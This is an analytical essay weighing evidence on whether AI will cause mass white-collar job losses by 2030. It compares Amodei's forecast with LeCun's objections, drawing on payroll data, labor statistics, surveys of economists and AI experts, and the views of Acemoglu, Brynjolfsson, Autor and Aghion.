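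Newer figures on job postings suggest the opposite. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September. Revelio sells workforce data, and two months is a short period. Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring, since AI makes it easy for firms to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. Still, the ADP figures stop in June, so the gap they show may have stopped growing since then.

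### Anthropic's own research

Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found a similar but weaker pattern. In a paper reported by TechInformed, a technology news site, they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations. They measured exposure by both what people use Claude for and what AI could do in theory.

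Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to track how often young people start new jobs. The rate held steady at about 2% a month in occupations with no measured exposure, but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed ones. Averaged over the years since ChatGPT's release, hiring into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. They found no such drop for workers over 25.

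The chart of these rates originally had its two labels reversed, and Anthropic corrected it on 8 March 2026, TechInformed noted. The error made exposed occupations appear to be the ones still hiring.

The absence of a rise in unemployment is limited reassurance for graduates, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A law graduate who has never worked and can't find a job therefore does not raise the unemployment rate for legal occupations. Unemployment by occupation is a poor test of whether AI is keeping beginners out, though it is reasonable for checking whether AI is pushing out experienced workers.

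Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group also found no sign that AI was pushing people out of work. According to Brookings, their study found that unemployment rose less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI.

McCrory updated the unemployment analysis for his July 2026 essay and again found that workers in jobs Claude often automates had done no worse than others. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also pointed to a healthy wider labor market, with about as many job openings as unemployed people. But he acknowledged that hiring of young people into highly exposed jobs had slowed over the past year.

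He attributed the lack of damage to AI's uneven abilities. The Labor Department's list of occupations includes none in which Claude handles every task. This protects workers less than it seems, because employers could stop needing most of the people in an occupation even if some of its tasks still require a person.

McCrory's employer would benefit from evidence that its product does little harm. But his results on young workers broadly agree with those from Stanford, and his conclusion about unemployment is awkward for the company's chief executive, so there is no obvious sign that the company's interests shaped his findings.

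### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked at the whole economy rather than a single age group. It measured how fast the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, had changed since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. In October 2025, after 33 months of data, the lab's researchers reported broad stability in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix had been changing at about the same pace as it did after office computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

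This is good evidence that AI had not transformed the labor market by mid-2025. It doesn't contradict the ADP study, though, because a measure of the mix of occupations could easily miss the losses among young workers. If a software firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a beginner, the mix stays the same. Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their losses in exposed occupations come to at most about 0.6% of all the jobs in it.

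### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Comparing occupations always leaves doubt about the cause, because occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways. A more direct test is whether junior jobs disappear at the firms that adopt AI. The Stanford team could not run this test because ADP hides its clients' identities from researchers.

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours through December 2024, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and for similar people who did not use chatbots.

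Pay and hours changed by about the same amount in both groups. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day and of those who reported saving a lot of time.

Humlum and Vestergaard's result on young workers is the most serious challenge to the idea that AI is already taking junior jobs. They found the same decline in early-career employment in AI-exposed Danish occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut junior jobs no more than others did. If chatbots were doing the juniors' work, the workplaces that encouraged their use should have made larger cuts.

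The comparison is imperfect, however. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, about 41% of workers used chatbots even where employers did nothing to support their use, against 93% where employers offered encouragement, training and company tools. The study therefore compares heavy use with moderate use, which makes any effect harder to detect. Firms that have not adopted AI might also stop hiring juniors, either because they expect to use it later or because competitors that use it are taking their customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar objections to studies of this kind.

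The Danish data also end in December 2024, when few firms had AI agents that could finish a project by themselves, so they offer limited evidence about 2026. The end date doesn't fully explain why the Danish and American results differ, because the American ADP records already showed a large gap by 2024.

Some of the Danish findings support LeCun's expectation that people will move on to new work. About 17% of chatbot users at supportive workplaces had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% where employers took no initiative. Most users, 85%, spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or clerical work, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These gains went mostly to people who already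 had jobs, so they are weak evidence of whether firms will need as many beginners.

### The American job market in November 2026

The wider American labor market had stalled by late 2026 but was nowhere near mass unemployment. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0%. The Labor Department cut its earlier counts for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

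A change of 6,000 jobs is too small to mean much in a country with about 160 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics called payrolls "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026). The pattern across industries doesn't suggest that AI is causing job losses either. Leisure and hospitality, where much of the work is cooking, serving and cleaning, lost the most jobs, 31,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, partly because of investment in AI.

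The low unemployment rate is partly misleading because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Some of them may have given up on finding work, while others will have retired or gone back to college. Even if all 1 million had kept looking for work and found none, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%, given a labor force of about 168 million. That is less than half the low end of Amodei's 10–20% range.

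Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong". He thinks employers want to hire but can't find people, because almost everyone who wants a job has one. That would be the opposite of displacement. Wage growth casts doubt on his view, because hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and employers desperate for workers usually have to offer bigger raises. The figures better fit a market with few hires and few layoffs, which is especially hard on people trying to enter it.

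A low unemployment rate in 2026 is consistent with both LeCun's view and Amodei's, so none of this evidence favors either. Smaller effects would also be slow to show up in the rate. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that natural disasters, economic disruptions and the seasons all move the unemployment rate, which makes it hard to pick out the effect of firms gradually adopting AI.

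### Is AI a scapegoat for layoffs?

In April, LeCun called AI "a good scapegoat" for layoffs that he blamed more on uncertainty about trade. He was describing what economists call *AI washing*, which means blaming job cuts on AI when they have other causes.

Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count starts in May 2023, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, which adds that companies blamed AI for only about 1,200 cuts in October 2026.

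The 208,000 cuts attributed to AI over 42 months average about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Even if every company told the truth about its reasons, AI would account for very few of the layoffs since 2023. The cuts total about 0.13% of all American jobs, and that may overstate the jobs lost. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) describes them as announced cuts, and firms don't always carry out everything they announce.

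The count records the reasons companies gave for layoffs, whether or not they were true, and companies have a clear motive to exaggerate AI's role. Brookings notes that chief executives are under pressure to show that they are using AI, and that they can "more proudly blame AI" for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. No audit of individual announcements has turned up, so the share of the 208,000 that is AI washing is unknown.

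Some indirect evidence supports LeCun. If AI were driving layoffs, workers in exposed occupations should be losing their jobs more often, but the ADP records show young workers leaving such jobs less often than before. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (October 2025) also attributed weak hiring more to economic conditions and government actions than to automation. That fits his general point, but the article predates his rebuke by six months and doesn't show that trade was the main cause.

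However, a study of California unemployment insurance claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Goldman's analysts wrote in August that AI's effect on hiring was clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". The worst affected fields include marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. By late October, Goldman also saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

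Wilkins doubts that AI caused the cuts, partly because one workplace analytics company found that people who use AI work 90 minutes longer a day. This argument is weak because longer hours could equally mean that fewer people are doing the same amount of work, and Brookings found that most studies of individual firms report productivity gains.

LeCun is therefore probably right that AI was not the main cause of layoffs in general. It is much less certain whether companies used AI as an excuse in most of the cases where they cited it. That question also matters less to Amodei's forecast than it appears to, because Goldman's count leaves out junior jobs that firms left unfilled.

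Press reports have compared the 208,000 cuts with 319,000 extra construction jobs at data centers, also a Goldman estimate. Subtracting one from the other would be a mistake because the first figure is a total of company announcements, while the second is an estimate of how far employment is above its trend. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician at a building site, and the construction jobs may end once the data centers are built.

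Losing a job seems to be harder on older workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported Goldman's findings that workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. Among the telephone operators, too, older women who lost their jobs did worse than the young women who never got one. So the lack of a gap among experienced workers in the ADP records doesn't mean that the few who are laid off recover easily.

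### From 2026 data to a 2030 forecast

Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030, and a small loss by 2026 could still grow into a large one or remain small. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 3% a year between November 2022 and June 2026. It would have to fall by about 13% a year to halve in five years. These workers are only a rough stand-in for entry-level white-collar staff, but they are the closest group with good data.

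The table follows three possible paths from a starting level of 100 in May 2025.

| Path | May 2026 | May 2027 | May 2028 | May 2029 | May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 3% every year | 97 | 94 | 91 | 89 | 86 |
| Falls 13% every year | 87 | 76 | 66 | 57 | 50 |
| Falls 3% in the first year, and the rate doubles each year | 97 | 91 | 80 | 61 | 32 |

The payroll data are hard to reconcile with the middle path. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the shortfall in exposed occupations grew from 15% to 19%, so young people's employment in those occupations fell by about 5% relative to other occupations. If the forecast is right, most of the losses are still to come and will have to happen faster.

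The top and bottom paths are identical in the first year, so the same data can't distinguish them. Amodei's forecast would be badly wrong on the top path, and job losses would exceed it on the bottom one. Choosing between them requires judging how quickly AI will improve and how quickly firms will use it, and past employment figures contain little information about either.

Employment data also lag behind the technology. The latest ADP records are from June, and the best AI agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. Any effect of the newer agents on what firms want from junior staff could not yet appear in the data. Brookings argues more generally that any finding about today's AI is a weak signal about the future, because earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data and AI keeps changing.

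The state of the economy could also be hiding an effect. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A firm that could manage with fewer people may put off layoffs until sales fall. If so, the small number of layoffs so far reflects the economy more than AI, and the next recession would be a better test. One in 11 American workers is about 15 million people. If they all lost their jobs at once and found no others, unemployment would reach about 13%, which is within Amodei's range. If the losses were spread over many years, most of those people would probably find other work and the rate would rise far less.

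A recession would also make the cause harder to identify, because unemployment would rise even without AI. The most useful comparisons would then be between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and between young and experienced workers within those occupations. Brynjolfsson's team now publishes these figures every month. In the table's scenarios, slow decline and accelerating decline would be only 3 points apart in May 2027, probably too little to distinguish from noise, but 11 points apart a year later.

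## Whether economists are better judges than AI leaders

Employment figures up to 2026 can't show what will happen by 2030, so anyone who wants a view on Amodei's forecast has to rely partly on somebody's judgment. LeCun's April posts say whose, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The effect of a technology on jobs is a question of labor economics.
2. AI scientists and chief executives have not studied labor economics.
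3. Economists have, some of them for a whole career.
4. So the public should believe economists about AI and jobs, and not AI leaders.

In May, LeCun added a separate argument, telling Axios that chief executives gain from making their products sound powerful. This objection concerns motive rather than expertise, so it would apply even to a chief executive with a doctorate in labor economics. Such a motive is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but a biased person can still be right.

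Neither argument shows that the forecast is false. At most, they are reasons not to believe it on Amodei's word.

### What a jobs forecast needs

Economists have generally studied labor markets, and AI leaders generally have not. The claim that forecasting job losses from AI belongs to labor economics is weaker. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that any such forecast combines a view of what AI will be able to do with a view of how the economy will adopt it. Economists have special training only in the second part, how firms, customers and workers respond.

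Suppose 100 analysts at a research firm each write one report a week, and the firm sells each report for $1,000. The price falls in proportion to the labor each report takes, and every $10 price cut brings in three more orders a week.

| Share of each report AI can do | Reports per analyst | Price | Orders a week | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 2 | $500 | 250 | 125 |
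| Nine-tenths | 10 | $100 | 370 | 37 |

Every row uses the same economic assumptions, but the firm hires 25 analysts if AI can do half the work and loses 63 if it can do nine-tenths. An economist who knew exactly how customers respond to prices still couldn't predict which will happen without a view on AI. An AI researcher who knew exactly what AI will be able to do couldn't predict it either, because the result also depends on how customers respond to prices. If AI does half the work and lower prices bring in no new orders, the firm needs 50 analysts, not 125.

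LeCun knows more about what AI can do than most labor economists, so he goes too far when he tells people to ignore AI scientists, including himself, on AI's effect on labor. *Position* (2026) goes too far the other way by treating the prediction of that effect as a core problem of machine learning.

However, knowing how AI works doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. LeCun told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of expecting machines to overtake people too soon. He has made the opposite mistake himself, predicting in June 2023 that developers would almost completely abandon large language models within a few years, Fortune (2023) reported. More than three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI still build their products on them.

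### The racing boss and the fax machine

LeCun said that a tech chief executive knows as much about labor economics as the head of a Formula 1 team knows about thermodynamics. The comparison is partly fair, since running a company that builds engines doesn't teach anyone thermodynamics. But the head of a team employs engineers who know the subject, and sees test results for next year's car before outsiders do. Amodei likewise employs economists and sees models that Anthropic hasn't released. One X user, quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, said Amodei probably has contacts in many industries. Those contacts should tell him something about how firms use AI, though mostly about firms that were keen to buy it.

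The comparison supports LeCun's argument more when the boss and the engineers disagree. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, expects no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI by mid-2027, and he is surely a better guide than Amodei to the state of the labor market. But his outlook still depends on what AI can do. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory accepts that standard economic models allow for something like a "singularity", meaning runaway growth, if AI starts to automate innovation.

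Another X user brought up Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Krugman won the Nobel prize in economics ten years after writing this. LeCun replied that it is bad logic to conclude from one mistake by one laureate that all economists are wrong.

LeCun is right that one bad forecast doesn't discredit all economists, and the same logic applies to AI leaders. A proper test would compare many forecasts from each group, and nobody in the thread offered one. Krugman's mistake is still relevant because it was about a new technology. He expected the internet's growth to slow because most people have little to say to each other. His skill in economics did not keep him from misjudging how people would use it.

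A third user complained that economists are "not paid to be right". Academics lose little when their forecasts fail, but Amodei's pay doesn't depend on unemployment in 2030 either, so this is hardly a reason to prefer him.

### Calling a forecast wrong without being an authority

LeCun told people not to listen to him about jobs, so his verdict on Amodei counts only as a report of what economists think. Such a report can still be useful if it is accurate. Someone with no medical training can likewise say that a miracle cure doesn't work after reading what doctors say about it.

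The report was mostly accurate on unemployment. Karger and colleagues, who published their survey the month before LeCun's posts, found that the median economist expected 5% unemployment in 2030, and 6% even if AI advances very fast. Amodei's range was 10–20%. The economists' combined forecasts have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so 10% is about two standard deviations above the middle. Very roughly, they gave unemployment a one-in-twenty chance of reaching that level. This supports calling Amodei's forecast wrong about what will probably happen, but it doesn't rule out unemployment that high.

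Economists are less united on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, published around June. Eight expected no net change, three expected net growth, and five expected net losses, though the losses might be small.

LeCun later signed a statement that is hard to reconcile with his argument from history and with his claim, two months before its release, that nothing about AI was qualitatively different. Wong (2026), in *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*, lists him among the signers of "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders released in July. According to the statement, AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and large-scale job displacement is one of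 the risks.

Someone who defers to economists might well sign, and the words "may" and "could" commit LeCun to little. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) observes that the organizers won such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague". Still, if he thinks a faster and larger transformation is possible, he can't also be sure that the old pattern will hold.

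### Who gains from which forecast

Anthropic's sales give Amodei a motive to exaggerate, but LeCun has since weakened his own case on this point. In October he told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman talk about AI killing everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says. The marketing remark was about extinction, though, and a forecast about jobs makes better advertising because some employers would like a product that replaces staff.

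Amodei's softer message in May is also a problem for the argument. Fortune reported that he gave it at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services, with the head of a large bank beside him. A critic who says he first alarmed the public to impress investors could just as easily say he later reassured it to please a customer. If the same commercial motive can explain both forecasts, it is little help in judging either.

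LeCun's technical doubts about language models, which he summed up at Brown University as "AI sucks", also help his company, AMI Labs, because its alternative would look less necessary if language models were about to do most office work. His argument from economic history is less obviously self-serving, because AMI Labs' systems, if they work, should threaten more kinds of jobs than language models do.

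In June 2025, LeCun echoed objections to the forecast from Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the AI industry. Nvidia does best when customers think AI is powerful and governments think it is harmless. Huang's reassurance therefore deserves as much skepticism as Amodei's warning, and LeCun's advice to ignore chief executives would mean dismissing Huang's altogether.

### Surveys of economists and AI experts

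Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organizations) between October 2025 and February 2026. They also surveyed 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a charity that LeCun distrusts, funded the study. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The results mostly favor LeCun's view, so there is no obvious sign that the funding influenced them.

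Respondents estimated the odds of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents, and works as cheaply and reliably as they do.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% |
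| *If progress is rapid:* | | |
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050 | 6% | 8% |
| White-collar share of the labor force in 2050 (20.4% in 2025) | 20–21% | 18% |
| Labor's share of income in 2050 (55.5% in 2025) | 45% | 40% |

The economists and AI experts expect similar progress in AI and differ mainly over its long-run effects. Even the AI experts, assuming rapid progress, put unemployment in 2050 below the range Amodei gave for the next one to five years. His forecast is an outlier among both AI experts and economists.

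The economists expect rapid AI progress to reduce employment, but mostly through people leaving the labor force. They forecast that 59.3% of adults will be in the labor force in 2030 if progress is rapid and 61.5% if it is slow. With about 270 million adults, the difference is roughly 6 million people, few of whom would count as unemployed.

Only about 3% of invited experts finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names, so the results are weak evidence of what people like LeCun's five think. The AI company staff were researchers and engineers, not chief executives. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled forecasts toward the past.

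That last problem matters because the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is surprisingly mild. They explained it by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. This explanation may reflect knowledge of how slowly firms change, or a habit of assuming that AI will behave like earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

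Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about AI, not about economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that growth forecasts vary so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

Karger and colleagues found that their economists disagreed more about what a given level of AI would do than about how far AI will get. Differences over AI's effects explained 15% of the variation in their unemployment forecasts for 2030, while differences over its progress explained only 0.2%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Among LeCun's five economists, for example, Aghion's published estimates of AI's yearly boost to productivity are at least seven times Acemoglu's.

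This doesn't quite refute Cunningham, because Amodei's disagreement with economists could still be mostly about AI, even if economists disagree with each other mostly about other things. Amodei expects that, well before 2031, AI will be able to do most or all jobs, which may go beyond what many respondents pictured as rapid progress.

Economists also lack good measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo compared five such measures and found that they disagree most about the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

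Nobody can yet say whether economists or AI experts forecast better, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* acknowledges, because the first forecasts can't be checked until 2030. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of freelance programming jobs that take a day. By November 2026, the best agent was already completing 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, which cover many fields and typically take a professional more than a day. Both groups had given the slow scenario nearly a 40% chance, so this is an early hint that both may have underestimated AI at desk work.

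Economists disagree about what AI can do even in their own offices. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) writes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when he ran it. Many friends and former colleagues reacted badly when he first made a similar claim. He says he may be wrong, but he worries about "unrealistic denials of risks" in a profession whose junior staff learn by doing the work that AI might take.

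## What the economists LeCun named have said

LeCun told people to learn about AI and jobs from Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson, Philippe Aghion and Andrew McAfee. None of the five seems to have predicted lasting mass unemployment, so LeCun read them correctly on that point. But only Aghion's views sound much like LeCun's. Acemoglu expects AI to cost jobs on balance, and Brynjolfsson thinks it will change work faster than the Industrial Revolution did.

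### Acemoglu

On 18 April 2026, the day of LeCun's first post, Acemoglu told a conference in Toronto that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to Amodei's and Altman's predictions. He called this "good news if you want to actually do regulation" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

He answered Amodei's forecast directly in a Business Insider interview, which MIT dates to 22 April. Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO's 'white-collar bloodbath' prediction* (2026) reported him saying that technologists are prone to "motivated reasoning". They believe in their models partly because the belief helps them compete and raise money. People can reason this way and be entirely sincere, so the charge is subtler than one of salesmanship.

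Acemoglu also thought Amodei might be overlooking how "messy" office jobs are. Coding, translation and customer service are vulnerable to AI, but people in those jobs also interpret, sympathize and solve problems. Whether they lose their jobs depends on how firms adopt AI, whether new work appears and how wages respond.

In this debate, Acemoglu is best known for his very low estimate of AI's effect on productivity, first published in 2024. He was still giving a similar figure in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reported it as a gain of about 0.55% in total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital that go into it) over the next decade, with firms profitably automating only about 5% of tasks in the near term.

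The gain is roughly the share of tasks that firms automate, measured by cost, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. A gain of 0.55% from 5% of tasks therefore implies an average saving of about 11%. The other rows of the table are invented.

| Share of tasks automated | Average saving on those tasks | Approximate productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
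| 20% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |

In the third row, machines replace people in four times as much work as in the second, yet productivity rises less. A low productivity estimate is therefore weak evidence that few jobs will be lost. In Acemoglu's task model, machines that save firms only a little money are the worst for workers. About 161 million Americans are employed, and 5% of their work is equivalent to roughly 8 million jobs, although that work would be spread over many more people, most of whom would still have other tasks.

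Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AI is near that point. He said in Toronto that if developers get there, it will be "goodbye to jobs". His reassurance about the next few years therefore depends on his judgment of how close AI is to AGI, while LeCun's argument from history is supposed to hold however good AI gets.

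Acemoglu also rejects LeCun's picture of the future of work, in which everyone becomes a boss of AI agents. The *New York Times* discussion *Who Will Actually Thrive in the Hybrid A.I.-Human Work Force* (Acemoglu, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) considered an imaginary developer, Marcus Chen, who supervises agents from his beach house. Acemoglu said it wasn't realistic to think that 100 million people would work like Chen. He called the idea that agents will do much of the work under human supervision "very unrealistic", and added that it would be horrible if it were realistic. He also said AI was changing things much faster than the Industrial Revolution did and affecting many sectors at once, which are two of Amodei's reasons for expecting a break with the past.

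Acemoglu's greatest fear is political. He told Business Insider that American democracy would not survive the loss of 20% of jobs. In June he said that wherever 30 or 40% of new graduates could not find work, "you've had revolutions". He was describing the consequences of such losses, not predicting that they would happen. Still, the second scenario is fairly close to what Amodei's forecast would mean for graduates, so Acemoglu thinks Amodei is wrong about the timing but probably right about how serious the consequences would be.

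By August, Acemoglu was giving AI more credit. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said people would have to ignore the obvious to think AI is a "stochastic parrot", a system that only strings together plausible words. He praised its mathematical proofs but saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and noted that employment in customer service had barely moved. He said he was "very worried" about the outcome unless society redirects AI soon.

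### Brynjolfsson

Brynjolfsson places himself between people in Silicon Valley who predict catastrophe and economists who expect AI to raise productivity by fractions of a percent, according to *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when machines did for physical work what they are now doing for mental work. "I think it's going to be bigger and 10 times faster", he said.

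That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that nothing about this revolution is qualitatively different. If careers last 40 years, the whole workforce turns over twice during a change that takes 80 years, and many people adapt by choosing a different first job from their parents'. If the change takes eight years, only about a fifth of workers retire while it happens, and the rest have to adjust in mid-career, as the older telephone operators did.

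Brynjolfsson doesn't appear to have said whether he expects lasting mass unemployment. At a 2026 Stanford summit, he said he was "pretty confident" that AI would bring productivity gains and wealth, but "really concerned" that the gains would be uneven and that "a lot of people will be hurt in a significant way" (SIEPR, *AI's on the job*, 2026). He expected "much more striking effects" on the overall labor market if the fall in hiring spread beyond the most exposed occupations. He wanted better real-time data and more training programs.

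He is most confident about productivity. He has a ten-year bet with the economist Robert Gordon that it will be significantly higher by the end of the decade, and says he is "already ahead". He is more cautious about the shortfall in young people's employment that his payroll study found. He left the cause open when he told Lichtenberg, "Whatever it is, it's not going away".

Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu argue about productivity in public and in private. "I don't get how he has such low productivity numbers", Brynjolfsson said of Acemoglu in June. But both want firms to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and Acemoglu calls Brynjolfsson "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI". Although LeCun named Brynjolfsson in his rebuke of Amodei, Brynjolfsson's research provides the best evidence so far for a milder version of Amodei's warning.

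### Autor

Autor worries less about the number of jobs than about what people's skills will be worth. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that very powerful AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs. They begin with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Forty years ago, both did routine record-keeping, and computers seemed likely to make both obsolete.

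Computers affected pay differently in the two occupations because they took over different parts of the work. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks. The remaining work required more expertise, so fewer people could do it and it paid more. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, so more people could do the remaining work and pay fell.

Automation could affect junior lawyers in two ways. If software sorts the documents and leaves a person to judge which argument will persuade a court, the work will pay well but few beginners will be ready for it. If software writes the argument and leaves a person to upload files and check the formatting, firms can hire people without law degrees and pay them less. New law graduates lose in both cases, even though the unemployment rate may not rise.

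Autor is not at all sure which outcome is more likely. He and Thompson call the future highly uncertain and say it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive. Their scenarios run from gradual automation to "complete human labor obsolescence". LeCun treats history as ruling out obsolescence, but Autor thinks people should prepare for it.

Autor has also been hopeful. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?* points readers to an essay in which he explored whether AI could help rebuild the middle class. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil sorts participants in the debate by how soon they expect reliable AI and how much new work they expect. He places Autor among "the excited", with an asterisk beside his name, Acemoglu among "the patient" and Amodei among "the alarmed".

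In February 2026, Autor, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson presented a paper in Washington on AI that supports human expertise. According to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for 'Pro Worker-AI' Plan In New Paper* (2026), the panel thought the United States was not on a path to prevent the worst disruptions to work.

Autor also thinks AI has spread very quickly. In a January interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Jobs Interview with David Autor* (2026), he said that at least half of workers were using it in their jobs, many without their employers' knowledge. This counts somewhat against LeCun's expectation of a 15-year wait for results, though a worker who privately uses a chatbot hasn't changed how the firm operates.

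### Aghion and McAfee

Aghion's view is much closer to LeCun's. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel argued in *Ignore the doomsayers* (2025) that AI can drive both growth and jobs. In June 2026, Aghion told an audience in Barcelona that automation had not destroyed jobs and warned against over-regulating the technology (Ara, *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring...*, 2026).

IESE Insight, a business school's publication, gives the usual argument for this view, which is that a firm that automates sells more and therefore needs more people. The argument is good for a single firm but weaker for a whole industry, because some of the new customers come from competitors. Suppose two accounting firms employ 100 people each. One automates, cuts its prices and takes half the other's clients. It grows to 120 employees while its rival shrinks to 50. Anyone who studied only the first firm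 would conclude that automation had created 20 jobs, but the two firms together have lost 30.

Aghion's optimism depends on government action. He expects some jobs to disappear while others appear, and he fears that without proper support for those who lose out, frustration could feed populism. WBJ's *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion* (2026) reports that he favors "flexicurity", a system best known from Denmark, in which firms can dismiss people fairly easily but the state pays generous benefits and helps them retrain. In April he described AI as a horse that could run away unless somebody tamed it, an image used in the title of Mines Paris – PSL's *AI, a "runaway horse" to be tamed to transform the economy* (2026).

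He expects far more growth from AI than Acemoglu does. WBJ gives his estimate as about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which adds up to roughly 7% after ten years, or 13 times Acemoglu's figure. Ara's article is inconsistent, with one percentage point a year in the headline and slightly more than one over a decade in the text. The headline is closer to the WBJ figure.

The economist who expects the most from AI is the least worried about jobs, while the one who expects the least is among the most worried. They disagree about whether firms will use AI mainly to make and sell more or mainly to replace people at a small saving, so someone who followed LeCun's advice would have to choose between their views.

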